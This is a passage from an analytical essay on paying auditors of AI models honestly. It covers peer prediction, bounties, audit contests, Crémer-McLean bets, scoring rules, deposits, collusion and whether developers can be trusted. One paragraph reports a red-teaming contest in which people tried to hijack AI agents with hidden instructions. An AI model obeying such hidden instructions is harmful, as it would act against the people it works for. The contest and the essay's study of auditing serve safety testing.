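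In this small example, the payments create a temptation to misreport that wouldn't exist without them. They are more useful when a value of 0.5 is also possible. If 2, 0.5 and −1 are equally likely, an auditor who values a delay at 0.5 expects 1.17 from honesty, 1.00 from claiming 2 and 0.83 from claiming −1, again leaving aside what she owes. Honesty is also best for the other two types, and the payments still balance, which no dominant-strategy scheme could achieve with the same decision rule. However, an auditor who values a delay at 0.5 would do better to claim 2 if she thought the chance of Ben reporting −1 was above two thirds.

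The mechanism also assumes that Ana's value tells her nothing about Ben's, which is doubtful if both base their views on tests of the same model. If she wants a delay because her test raised a flag, and their errors have the correlation of 0.5 discussed earlier, she puts the chance that Ben also saw a flag at 0.75. At that probability, she no longer has a reason to be honest. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet prove that balanced payments can still exist when beliefs vary with values, under a further condition. With three or more people, such payments exist for almost every pattern of beliefs, but the developer has to know the pattern.

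Both mechanisms also select the decision that suits the auditors best, which may not be the safest. A developer that wants to learn about its model would usually do better to hire auditors with no stake in the release. It could then divide a fixed sum among them according to their accuracy, wherever it can check their findings.

### Bounties and audit contests

A bounty has no built-in limit on its total cost. At $10,000 for each serious flaw, a model with three flaws costs the developer $30,000 and one with 40 costs $400,000. The developer can cap the cost by paying only the first finder. Under its 2026 rules, the Zero Day Initiative, which runs hacking contests, sets a prize for each target and gives it to the first contestant who breaks in. Other organisers divide a fixed prize among everyone who finds something.

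Code4rena's *Awarding* page sets out the rules of one such organiser, which ran contests to find flaws in blockchain software. It announced its closure in 2026, according to AMBCrypto's *Immunefi takes over Code4rena's 'wardens'*. If n people report the same high-risk flaw, each receives

10 × 0.85ⁿ⁻¹ / n

shares of the prize. A sole finder gets 10 shares, two finders get 4.25 each, and three get 2.41 each. CodeHawks' *Payouts* page has a similar formula, with 5 in place of 10 and 0.9 in place of 0.85.

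Suppose the prize is $30,000 and Ana reports one high-risk flaw. Leaving out bonuses, her award depends on Ben as follows.

| What Ben reports | Ana's shares | All shares | Ana's award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 10 | $30,000 |
| The same flaw | 4.25 | 8.5 | $15,000 |
| A different high-risk flaw | 10 | 20 | $15,000 |
| The same flaw and one other | 4.25 | 18.5 | $6,892 |
| Three different high-risk flaws | 10 | 40 | $7,500 |

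Ben can reduce Ana's award by reporting the flaw she found or by reporting other flaws. Ana still never loses prize money by reporting a genuine flaw, because a report can't reduce her fraction of the shares, but she may gain very little. In a sample calculation by Code4rena, the sole finder of one flaw receives about $4,799, while a person who fully reports a flaw that 18 others also found receives about $17. An award of $17 is far too small to outweigh $300 in future work, although the developer loses little if one of 19 finders keeps quiet.

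Ana may have more reason to withhold a flaw that only she has found. If she has two flaws and Ben reports nothing, a bounty pays her for both, but in a contest the first already wins her the whole $30,000 and the second adds nothing. If she expects little competition, she may do better to save the second for another contest.

Code4rena designed its formula partly to discourage people from entering under several names, but the formula does this only when a flaw has a single finder. If Ana is the only finder, reporting the flaw from two accounts cuts her shares from 10 to 8.5. If Ben has also reported it, a second account raises her shares from 4.25 to 4.82 and cuts his from 4.25 to 2.41.

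The cost of some contests depends on what the participants find. Zellic, which owned Code4rena, refunded 96 per cent of the prize if nobody found a high-risk or medium-risk flaw. In the Ethereum Foundation's *Ethereum Fusaka Audit Competition*, the prize ranged from $50,000 to $2 million depending on the worst flaw found. These rules cap the developer's spending and save it money when the software turns out to be sound.

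AI companies use contests too. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes one with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, in which people tried to hijack AI agents with hidden instructions. In another contest, the organiser, Gray Swan, split $3,000 for each model among the successful attacks on it. Contestants broke one model 1,723 times, for $1.74 a break, and another 1,312 times, for $2.29. Splitting a fixed sum draws effort towards models that are harder to break, since a model broken only ten times would have paid $300 a break, but it pays little for each weakness in a model that has many.

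A contest could keep both the total and the reward per flaw fixed by using the formula for sharing a sum by accuracy, with the number of confirmed flaws as the score. With $30,000 for Ana and Ben, each would start with $15,000, and each confirmed flaw would add $5,000 to the finder's pay and take $5,000 from the other's. Ana's reward for reporting a flaw would no longer depend on what Ben found. But if he found four flaws and she found none, she would owe $5,000, and an organiser can't easily collect money from strangers who enter an open contest.

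## Can an honest auditor be made to lose money?

Several of the schemes described so far can leave an honest auditor owing money. Under a scoring rule, she owes money when a risk she reported doesn't materialise, and under the four-model determinant scheme she sometimes owes $181,000. A contract can offer two levels of protection. Under limited liability, no payment is negative, so she never owes the developer anything. Ex post individual rationality also requires the payment to cover her costs in every outcome. A bounty meets the first condition but not the second, because a hunter who searches for a month and finds nothing owes nothing but isn't paid for the work.

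Many auditors couldn't pay a large penalty. Bounty hunters are hard to fine, and audit firms are mostly small. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* counts over 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which added about £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024, an average of just under £2 million each. A firm of that size can't credibly promise to pay several million dollars, and a careful one would refuse the contract.

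### Crémer and McLean's bet

If auditors could lose any amount, a developer that knew their beliefs could save a lot of money with a method from auction theory. A bidder usually keeps some profit because the seller doesn't know how much she values the object. Crémer and McLean showed in *Optimal Selling Strategies under Uncertainty for a Discriminating Monopolist* (1985), and again in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* (1988), that when bidders have information about each other, a seller can often take all of this profit by having each bidder bet on what the others report.

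Suppose Ana gets her signal from a quick first look at the model and then decides whether to do a full audit. The full audit costs her $100,000 more after a flag than after a clear because she has more to investigate, and she bears this cost whatever she reports. The developer would like to pay the extra $100,000 only to auditors who incur it. But it can't observe the cost, so an auditor who saw a clear could claim the money by reporting a flag.

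The developer can attach a compulsory bet to the $100,000. Ana wins X if Ben also reports a flag and loses X if he reports a clear. After a flag she thinks the two equally likely, so the bet is worth nothing to her on average. After a clear she puts the chance of a flag from Ben at 0.235, so by reporting a flag she would expect

0.235X − 0.765X = −0.529X.

Setting this equal to −$100,000 gives X ≈ $189,000. With a bet of that size, a false flag gains her nothing on average, and a slightly larger bet would make it a loss. Honest auditors recover exactly their costs on average, and the developer's average extra cost is 0.32 × $100,000 = $32,000.

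When Ana honestly reports a flag, there is a 50% chance that Ben reports a clear. If he does, she owes the developer $89,000 and has also done $100,000 worth of extra work, so she loses $189,000 in total.

The amount she can win plus the amount she can lose must equal $100,000 divided by the gap between her two forecasts of Ben's report. The gap here is 0.265, so the total is $378,000. If the auditors' signals were right only 55 per cent of the time, the forecasts would be 0.473 and 0.467, and the total would rise to $15.6 million. An honest auditor who reported a flag would then win about $8.2 million or lose about $7.4 million, which is roughly three times what the average British assurance firm adds to the economy in a year.

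### Dominance doesn't prevent losses

A dominant-strategy scheme can impose the same kind of loss. Auction theorists often require dominant-strategy truthfulness and protection from loss together. Bachrach and colleagues, for example, call an auction dominant-strategy only if an honest bidder never loses by taking part, while they require Bayesian auctions to protect her only on average. But Crémer and McLean's 1988 paper covers auctions in which bidders have dominant strategies, and those auctions also depend on bets.

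*The relevance of private information in mechanism design* (Neeman, 2004) illustrates this with an example, restated here for two companies considering a shared test facility that costs $750,000. Each company values the facility at either $1 million or nothing, and believes there is a two-thirds chance that the other's value matches its own. A mechanism of the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves type makes honesty a dominant strategy, but it leaves a company that doesn't want the facility $167,000 worse off on average, so that company would refuse to take part. Neeman therefore adds a lottery in which each company receives $1 million if the other reports a low value and pays $1.5 million if the other reports a high one.

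A company's own report doesn't affect its lottery, so honesty remains dominant. Both kinds of company now break even on average, but a company that honestly says the facility is worthless to it has to pay $1.5 million one time in three.

### What protection costs

The developer can still use Ben's report to save money under limited liability, though not as much. In the example, its best option is to pay Ana's extra $100,000 as $200,000 if Ben also reports a flag and nothing if he doesn't. If Ana saw a clear, a false flag would then earn her 0.235 × $200,000 = $47,000 on average, so the developer has to pay her that much for reporting the clear.

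If honest auditors must always recover their costs, the developer loses the whole saving. It has to pay at least $100,000 for every flag, whatever Ben reports. An auditor could earn as much from a false flag, so the developer has to pay $100,000 for a clear too.

| What the contract guarantees an honest auditor | Extra pay for a flag, if Ben reports a flag / a clear | Extra pay for a clear | Average extra cost | Average extra cost with 55 per cent accuracy |
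|---|---|---|---|---|
| She recovers her costs on average | $289,000 / −$89,000 | $0 | $32,000 | $47,000 |
| She also never owes money | $200,000 / $0 | $47,000 | $64,000 | $99,300 |
| She always recovers her costs | $100,000 / $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |

With weak signals, limited liability alone removes nearly all of the saving. This fits Robert's 1991 proof, as Neeman recounts it, that the seller's profit changes smoothly with the prior when bidders are risk averse or have limited liability. Bidders keep some profit when their information is independent, so they must also keep some when it is nearly independent.

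A cautious auditor would want a large payment to take these bets, even if she could afford to lose. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) models this caution with exponential utility, under which a person's attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how much money she already has. An auditor of this kind who would only just accept an even chance of winning $200,000 or losing $100,000 would want about $76,000 to take the $189,000 bet, and about $7.2 million to take the one for 55 per cent signals.

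### Same beliefs, different costs

Neeman's main objection applies even to auditors who are rich and indifferent to risk. Suppose Cara, like Ana, sees a flag, but has better tools, so the full audit costs her only $40,000 extra. Both think there is a 0.5 chance that Ben will report a flag, so any bet on his report is worth the same to each of them. The developer therefore can't use bets to tell them apart. It has to either pay each of them $100,000, which gives Cara $60,000 more than the extra work costs her, or offer less and lose Ana.

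Crémer and McLean's method therefore works fully only if an auditor's beliefs reveal her costs. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, argue that this is rare, while *Beliefs, Payoffs, Information* finds it typical in models where a finite list of numbers describes each person. The disagreement depends partly on how one measures "typical". For auditors, Neeman's assumption that beliefs need not reveal costs seems safer, since wages and computing prices vary for reasons unrelated to the model under test.

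The developer can still use bets to keep findings honest. Ana and Cara would both still report their flags for $100,000. But the developer can no longer limit each auditor's pay to her costs.

### When the developer doesn't know the beliefs

The $189,000 bet is fair only to someone who puts the chance of a flag from Ben at 0.5. The optimist from the earlier example, whose prior is 0.05, puts that chance at 0.304 after a flag and expects to lose $74,000 on the bet, so the $100,000 no longer covers her extra costs. The pessimist, whose prior is 0.7, puts it at 0.421 after a clear and expects to lose only $30,000, so a false flag earns her $70,000.

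Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2018), in *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction*, study a designer who knows only a range of possible beliefs for each type of person and wants contracts that work across the whole range. Such bets can still work when the developer is slightly unsure what the auditor believes. If Ana's forecast might be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55 after a flag and from 0.20 to 0.28 after a clear, the developer can make the bet fair at 0.45 and raise the sum at stake from $378,000 to $588,000. This costs the developer more, because an auditor who believes 0.5 now expects to gain $29,000 from the bet.

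The method fails when doubts are larger. If the developer can't rule out either the optimist or the pessimist, no single bet can suit both, just as no single set of peer-prediction payments could keep both honest. Lopomo and colleagues prove that when the ranges of belief overlap enough, the designer can only offer everyone the same contract, and that under some further conditions the best such contract is a fixed payment.

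### A fee that covers the worst case

If the developer can check the finding later, it can reward honesty without knowing these beliefs, and it can protect the auditor by adding a large enough fee. Under the quadratic rule, with k dollars a point, Ana receives k(2sx − x²) for stating the probability x, where s is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Her lowest payment is −kx², when the event doesn't happen. Let c be her cost and h the highest probability that an honest auditor might state. The fee F then has to satisfy

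F − kh² ≥ c,

so the smallest fee that guarantees every honest auditor her cost is

F = c + kh².

The fee has to cover only honest reports. Someone who exaggerates beyond h may still lose money.

In the running example, suppose the truth about the model comes out within a year. Testing raises Ana's expected score by 0.042 points, so k must be about $14,200 to cover her $600 cost. An honest auditor never states more than 0.5, so the fee is $600 + 0.25k, or about $4,140.

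| What the developer guarantees | Fee | Lowest payment to an honest Ana | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana recovers her $600 on average | −$570 | −$4,110 | $600 |
| Ana also never owes money | $3,540 | $0 | $4,710 |
| Ana always recovers her $600 | $4,140 | $600 | $5,310 |
| So does any honest auditor, however high her estimate | $14,770 | $11,230 | $15,930 |

The last row is for a developer that doesn't know how confident its auditors might be, so it has to set h at 1.

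The part of the fee that protects the auditor is kh², so it doubles when the incentive k doubles. Weak signals raise the fee further because k must be larger to make testing worthwhile. With 55 per cent accuracy, k would have to be about $584,000 and the fee would rise to $32,600, even though an honest auditor would never state more than 0.234.

A developer with a limited budget has to accept a weaker incentive. It can do slightly better by paying

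c + k[1 − (s − x)²],

which rewards honesty equally strongly but always stays between c and c + k. If it can pay Ana at most $10,000, k is $9,400, and understating a risk of 0.3 as zero costs her $846. That outweighs $300 in future work, but not $1,000. To make the same lie cost $9,000, the developer would have to be ready to pay as much as $100,600.

Zhang and colleagues face the same choice with peer prediction, where they require that payments never be negative and that auditors expect to gain from taking part. If a scheme makes honesty best only on average, the developer must convert scores to money at a constant rate, or the auditor may want to misreport. A scheme that meets their stricter standard of stochastic dominance can pay a fixed bonus for scores above a threshold and nothing below it, so the auditor never owes anything.

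### A cheaper rule for buying effort

The quadratic rule is an expensive way to get an auditor to test. Liu and Saona look for the rule that would persuade an auditor to test even when testing costs the auditor as much as possible, given that payments must lie between zero and a maximum. The best rule needs only two bets, one for estimates above the prior and one for those below.

In the example, the developer would pay $5,000 for a correct flag, $1,250 for a correct clear and nothing for a wrong report. Without testing, Ana expects $1,000 from either report. Testing raises this to $1,600, and the extra $600 just covers her cost of testing. If the developer adds $600 to all three payments, so that she always recovers that cost, it pays $2,200 on average, compared with $5,310 under the quadratic rule.

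This cheaper rule again requires knowing the prior. After seeing a flag, the optimist thinks the model is unsafe with probability 0.174, below the developer's prior of 0.2. She expects $870 from reporting the flag and $1,030 from reporting a clear, so she hides the flag. Under the quadratic rule, she would report 0.174.

A fee also doesn't stop a cautious auditor from misstating her estimate. Liu and Saona show how to adjust the payments to make such an auditor honest, but the developer has to know how cautious she is. They also prove that a payment rule that works for every degree of caution can elicit little more than which outcome the auditor thinks is more likely. After a flag, Ana puts the chance that the model is unsafe at exactly 0.5, so she would have no useful answer to give.

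### Deposits that auditors lose for disagreeing

A developer that wants to fine auditors can ask them for a deposit. Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, propose this for auditors of "skills", packages of instructions and tools that AI agents load. At least five auditors put down deposits and vote "safe", vote "unsafe" or abstain. A skill passes if the "safe" votes, weighted by the voters' reputations, make up at least 60 per cent. An auditor who votes with the verdict earns up to a base reward R, and one who votes against it loses 2R from her deposit.

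Shen and colleagues say that honest voting strictly dominates dishonest voting and is part of the only equilibrium. But they analyse a game between a developer and one auditor, and assume that the other 19 auditors vote truthfully and the verdict matches the truth. The scheme is at best Bayesian truthful, because if the others approve everything without looking, an honest vote of "unsafe" loses 2R and a false vote of "safe" earns R.

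An honest majority doesn't protect an honest auditor from losing money either, because honest auditors make mistakes. Suppose Ana is one of five honest auditors, all with equal and full reputations and each right 80 per cent of the time. If 10 per cent of skills are unsafe and she sees a flag, she estimates a 31 per cent chance that the skill is unsafe. Voting "unsafe" puts her on the winning side 42 per cent of the time and costs her 0.73R on average. Voting "safe" puts her on the winning side 73 per cent of the time and earns her 0.19R on average, so she does better by hiding the flag even though everyone else is honest. If 20 per cent of skills are unsafe, she expects to lose 0.27R whichever way she votes, so she would rather abstain if that costs her nothing.

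Later evidence can correct some of this. If somebody proves that an approved skill was malicious, the auditors who approved it lose 2R each, and those who voted against it share 40 per cent of the proceeds. A lone dissenter among five would receive 3.2R, more than the 2R she lost at first. If she thinks the chance of such proof is above about 58 per cent, she does better to dissent than to join the other four, leaving aside her reputation. Two dissenters would receive only 1.2R each, leaving each with a net loss of 0.8R. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that dissenters may not recover all their money, and add a bonus to their reputation.

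The terms are especially harsh for newcomers. To discourage people from joining under many false names, the scheme pays a new auditor only a tenth of R for voting with the verdict but still takes 2R for voting against it. She has to vote with the verdict more than 95 per cent of the time to make a profit. The best single auditing method that Shen and colleagues tested was right 96 per cent of the time. In their simulation of 600 rounds, auditors who were right 80 per cent of the time increased their balance from 100 credits to 148, but the simulation paid everyone at the full-reputation rate. At the newcomer's rate, an auditor who voted with the verdict 80 per cent of the time would lose about a third of R per vote.

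A deposit scheme can spare people who make honest mistakes. In *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits*, the programmer Bram Cohen suggests charging hunters perhaps $100 per report and refunding it if the report was earnest, even if wrong. Some companies have suspended their bounty programmes because of fabricated reports, according to Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*. Cohen concedes that deposits would break with the traditions of bug hunting, and that scammers could invent projects full of security holes just to collect them. A well-known AI developer is unlikely to do that, but it would still decide which reports were earnest.

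## What if auditors collude or have other interests?

Auditors can still report dishonestly under a payment scheme that has been proven to make honesty their best choice. The proofs mostly apply to one auditor at a time, who cares only about her payment, understands how it works and trusts the developer to pay it.

### When both auditors always report a clear

Under peer prediction, the developer turns Ana's report into a forecast x of Ben's. The quadratic rule can be rescaled to keep scores between 0 and 1, so that she earns

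1 − (s − x)²

points, where s is 1 if Ben reports a flag and 0 if he reports a clear. If both auditors are honest, each averages 0.798 points. If both always report a clear, each scores 0.945 every time. Neither gains by breaking ranks, because a flag scores only 0.75. Always reporting a clear is therefore an equilibrium, and it pays more than honesty although nobody has tested anything.

Raising the payments makes this worse. To cover the $600 cost of testing, the developer has to pay about $26,800 per point. At that rate, two auditors who always report "clear" each earn about $3,900 more than honest ones, and also save the $600 by not testing.

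With two auditors and two possible findings, no other set of payments avoids the problem. For honesty to be Ana's best choice, a flag must pay her at least as much as a clear when Ben reports a flag, and a clear must pay her at least as much as a flag when he reports a clear. Agreeing therefore earns the highest payment available, and two auditors can collect it every time by settling on one report and both giving it.

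If there are more auditors, some can collude while the rest stay honest. In *Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size*, Han, Tao and colleagues (2025) calculated how many must join for collusion to raise their average score when the buyer scores each person against all the others. In their example with 100 workers, it takes just over a quarter. With ten auditors and the running example's probabilities, it takes three. Each would average 0.813 points by always reporting a clear, compared with 0.798 for honesty. A member of this group who saw a flag would still do slightly better to report it, but in a group of four she would gain by hiding it.

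Auditors can also end up always giving the same report without colluding. Suppose Ana's tests measure how dangerous a model is, and she flags it if the result is above some cut-off and clears it otherwise. If the developer pays equally for any match, she wants to report whatever Ben is more likely to report. If her result is right at the cut-off and she thinks Ben is slightly more likely to report a clear, she raises her cut-off. She then reports clears more often, which gives Ben a reason to raise his cut-off too. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) proves that, under fairly natural conditions, the two extremes where everyone gives the same report are stable, while at least one cut-off between them is unstable.

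### Swapping the labels

Some schemes, such as the determinant scheme for several models, pay honest auditors more than auditors who always report a clear. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) shows that this advantage doesn't extend to every kind of collusion when the developer doesn't know the prior. For example, Ana and Ben could test the model properly and then both report the opposite of what they saw, without being paid less.

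In the running example, an auditor sees a flag 32 per cent of the time. Imagine a mirror world where flags and clears trade places, so that she sees a flag 68 per cent of the time. Auditors who swap their reports in the example send the same reports as honest auditors in the mirror world, and expect the same reports from each other. A developer that doesn't know the prior can't tell the two groups apart, so it pays them the same on average. It also can't tell honest auditors in the example from swappers in the mirror world. If honesty paid strictly more than swapping in both worlds, then

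honest pay in the example > swapped pay in the example = honest pay in the mirror world > swapped pay in the mirror world = honest pay in the example,

which is impossible. In at least one of the worlds, swapping must pay as much as honesty or more.

Kong and Schoenebeck also designed a scheme that comes as close as this limit allows. Each auditor reports a finding and a forecast of the others' findings. Auditors earn more when their forecasts agree with those of colleagues who report the same finding, and everyone earns more when auditors with different findings make different forecasts. Auditors then earn as much by being honest as by swapping, and more than in any other equilibrium in which they all use the same strategy.

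Swapping is an unlikely form of collusion. The auditors would have to do all the work and coordinate perfectly, often for no extra money, and a developer would notice even if it knew only that flags should be rarer. Auditors have more to gain from copying a free signal, such as the developer's own safety report. In their study of spot checks, Gao and colleagues prove that when such a signal exists, no scheme based on reports alone can guarantee that honesty is the best-paid equilibrium, unless its designer knows the probabilities. The designer can't tell from the reports which signal the auditors used, and copying the free one also saves them the cost of testing.

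### A game about Halloween sweets

The theory doesn't predict which equilibrium people will choose. Gao, Mao and colleagues studied which one players chose in *Trick or Treat* (2014), the Mechanical Turk experiment mentioned earlier, where a flat fee produced more honesty than peer prediction. They recruited 1,988 players for 861 games. In each round, the players act as a group of children visiting one of two houses, chosen at random. One house gives out M&M's 20 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent, and the rest of the time they give out gummy bears. Each player privately receives a sweet and tells a clown which kind it was, and the clown pays according to everyone's claims. Most games lasted 20 rounds. Players couldn't talk to each other, but they saw a summary of earlier claims.

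| Payment per round | Players | Result by the end |
|---|---|---|
| $1.50 for matching M&M's, $1.20 for matching gummy bears, little for a mismatch | 3 | Everyone claimed M&M's in about 46% of games; about 5% or fewer were honest |
| $1.50 for any match, $0.10 for a mismatch | 3 | Everyone claimed gummy bears in 36% of games; fewer than 4% were honest |
| A rule under which identical claims are not an equilibrium | 4 | No game was honest |
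| $0.15 each if all claims are identical, $0.50 on average for honesty | 4 | No game was honest |
| A fixed $0.90 | 1 | Two thirds of players were honest in every round |

Under the second rule, players could have settled on either sweet, but they favoured gummy bears, which were slightly more common at 55 per cent. Some said afterwards that this was why. The third and fourth rules were meant to make collusion harder or less profitable, and largely did, but players didn't become honest. Under the third rule, more than half of the players made nearly random claims.

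The experiment probably overstates the risk for auditors in some ways. The instructions presented false claims as perfectly acceptable, while an auditor has a professional reputation to protect. Players with fixed pay also played alone, which may explain part of their honesty. The experiment may understate the risk in other ways, because auditors can talk to each other and the few firms that test the most capable models are likely to meet again.

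### When explaining the payments makes people less honest

A scoring rule based on later evidence makes honesty a dominant strategy and gives Ana no reason to coordinate with Ben. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) tests a version that pays in chances of winning a prize and shows that such a rule can still fail in practice, even though this version should work however cautious people are.

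In one experiment, researchers told students at the University of Pittsburgh the exact probability that a randomly chosen urn was red, such as 20 per cent, and asked them to report it. All the students heard that an accurate answer would give them the best chance of winning $8. One group of about 60 also saw how each answer would affect that chance. This group gave false answers 41.5 per cent of the time, compared with 21.7 per cent for a group that didn't see this information. When the true probability was not 50 per cent, the figures were 52.8 and 20.3 per cent, and the informed group's false answers tended to be too close to 50.

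An example helps to explain why. If the probability of red is 0.8, an honest answer wins 96 per cent of the time when the urn is red and 36 per cent when it is blue. Answering 0.7 wins 91 and 51 per cent of the time. This lowers the overall chance of winning from 84 to 83 per cent, but it looks attractive because it gives up only 5 points on red to gain 15 on blue. A calculator that worked out the overall chance reduced false answers to 32.5 per cent. Another group learned about the payments only from feedback after each round, and its false answers rose from 21.7 per cent in the first two rounds to 34.2 per cent in the last two.

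Danz and colleagues also showed 162 people the same pairs of chances without asking for a probability, and most didn't choose the pair with the best overall chance. Under the ordinary quadratic rule, which pays money directly, false answers were also more common when people saw the numbers (39.2 per cent) than when they didn't (25.6 per cent). *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* summarises an online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in which methods of this kind didn't always produce better data than asking people without paying for accuracy.

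Professional auditors may understand the payments better than students competing for $8, but they too lose little by making a small error. If Ana believes a risk is 0.05 and reports 0.15, she reports three times the risk she believes but lowers her chance of the prize by only one percentage point. Danz and colleagues found that a short verbal description of the rule, without numbers, did little harm, but an auditor negotiating a contract will want to see the numbers. Danz and colleagues also suggest asking less precise questions, for which the incentives can be stronger. A developer that would delay a release at a risk of 10 per cent could ask Ana only whether the risk is above that level.

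### An auditor who gains from good news

Suppose Ana understands the scoring rule perfectly but hopes for future work from the developer. She believes the risk is p and states r. A lower stated risk pleases the developer, so she gains b(1 − r) outside the scheme. The developer checks her report with probability q and pays by the quadratic rule, at L dollars a point. Leaving out fixed fees, she expects

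b(1 − r) + qL(2pr − r²).

Raising r slightly costs her b in future work and changes her expected score by 2qL(p − r), both per unit of r. The two balance when

r = p − b/(2Lq).

If b is $20,000, L is $200,000 and q is 0.2, she understates the risk by 25 percentage points, reporting a risk of 0.3 as 0.05. The lie earns her $5,000 in future work and costs her $2,500 in expected penalties, so a net gain of $2,500 is enough to make her hide most of the risk.

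Ana's best report still doesn't depend on what Ben does, so she has a dominant strategy, which is to lie. The scoring rule makes honesty dominant only for the interests the designer included, and the designer left out Ana's interest in the future work.

A developer that knew b could add the 25 points back, but only to reports above zero. Ana states zero for any risk of 0.25 or less, so the developer can't distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one. To keep her within one percentage point of the truth, the developer would have to raise L to $5 million. She would then owe $450,000 if she honestly reported 0.3 and the check found nothing, which is more than many small firms could deposit. Halving b reduces the error as much as doubling L does, without exposing her to larger losses. Random assignment, as in Gujarat, reduces b because the developer no longer chooses its next auditor.

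Under peer prediction, one auditor's side interests can also affect what another reports. Suppose the payments are just large enough to make testing worthwhile, and Ana would gain $300 from reporting a clear. If she sees a flag, she hides it once she thinks there is more than about a 22 per cent chance that Ben always reports a clear. Without her side interest, the threshold would be about 26 per cent. Ben's side interests give her more reason to suspect that he always reports a clear. Under a scoring rule based on later evidence, his side interests have no effect on her report.

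### Can the auditors trust the developer?

The developer may also gain by breaking the rules. It often judges whether a claim is valid, decides which findings to check, and keeps any money it doesn't pay out. In *Credible Auctions*, Akbarpour and Li (2020) studied a similar problem with auctioneers who communicate privately with each bidder.

If the winner of a second-price auction bids $100 and the next bid is $60, the auctioneer can charge her $99 instead of $60 and claim that someone else bid $99. Akbarpour and Li call such cheating "safe" if everything each participant sees has an innocent explanation. A mechanism is credible if its operator does at least as well by following the rules as by any safe form of cheating. They quote a Connecticut auctioneer who charged a trusting elderly customer his full bid on every lot, even when the next bid was considerably lower.

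Akbarpour and Li prove, under standard assumptions, that an auction designed to maximise revenue, in which only the winner pays, can have at most two of three properties: it uses a single round of sealed bids, it makes honesty a dominant strategy, and it is credible, meaning that the auctioneer can't gain by breaking the rules undetected. A developer that promises to pay the lowest bidder the second-lowest bid can pay less by inventing a rival bid below the real second-lowest. If it pays the winner her own bid, it has nothing to misstate, but she no longer has a dominant strategy. The developer could instead lower its offer step by step until only one firm is left. If it then pretended that a rival was still bidding, it might drive away the last real bidder.

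Payments for findings give the developer similar opportunities to cheat. Under the matching scheme, the developer owes $4,000 if Ana and Ben both report a flag. If neither sees the other's report, the developer can tell each of them that the other reported a clear, and pay nothing. Honest auditors disagree 32 per cent of the time, so one disagreement wouldn't show that the developer had lied. Three in a row would happen only about 3 per cent of the time if everyone were honest, so auditors who work for the developer regularly would soon become suspicious. But if Ana expects the developer to cheat every time, she has no financial reason to be honest, because her report no longer affects her pay.

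A fixed budget doesn't prevent this by itself. In the earlier example, Ana and Ben share $80,000 according to how well they predict a follow-up test. Ana, who stated the higher risk, receives $32,000 if the test finds nothing, and Ben receives $8,000 if it finds the behaviour. The developer can tell Ana that the test found nothing and Ben that it found the behaviour, then keep the other $40,000.

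The developer can also cheat by choosing which test results count. Suppose it secretly runs the follow-up test on every report, but counts the result as an official check only when the test finds nothing. At $200,000 a point, Ana can then lose $18,000 for honestly reporting a risk of 0.3, but can never collect the $102,000 she should receive if the test finds the behaviour. She does best by reporting zero, which may suit a developer that wants good news. Bounty hunters face a simpler risk, because when only the first finder is paid, a hunter who is told that somebody else was first usually can't tell whether it is true.

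Akbarpour and Li note that the problem disappears in an auction if everyone announces their bids publicly and at the same time. Similarly, once both reports are in, a developer could show them to both auditors, along with the test result. This would expose false disagreements and contradictory test results, but not secret tests or unfair judgements about whether a flaw is real. The developer may also be reluctant to share details of a flaw it hasn't fixed.

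With an escrow account, the developer would pay the largest sum it might owe, $4,000 under the matching scheme, to a third party before the audit starts. Any unspent money would have to go somewhere other than back to the developer, such as a fund for later audits, so that the developer couldn't save money by inventing a disagreement. But even with escrow, a developer that is eager to release a model has a reason to dismiss a real flaw.

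An outside judge could receive the reports directly, randomly choose which ones to check, run the tests and decide which claims are valid. The developer could then cheat in the ways described here only by influencing the judge. If the developer chose and paid the judge, she would have the same reason as Ana to please it, so someone else would have to appoint her and guarantee her fee.
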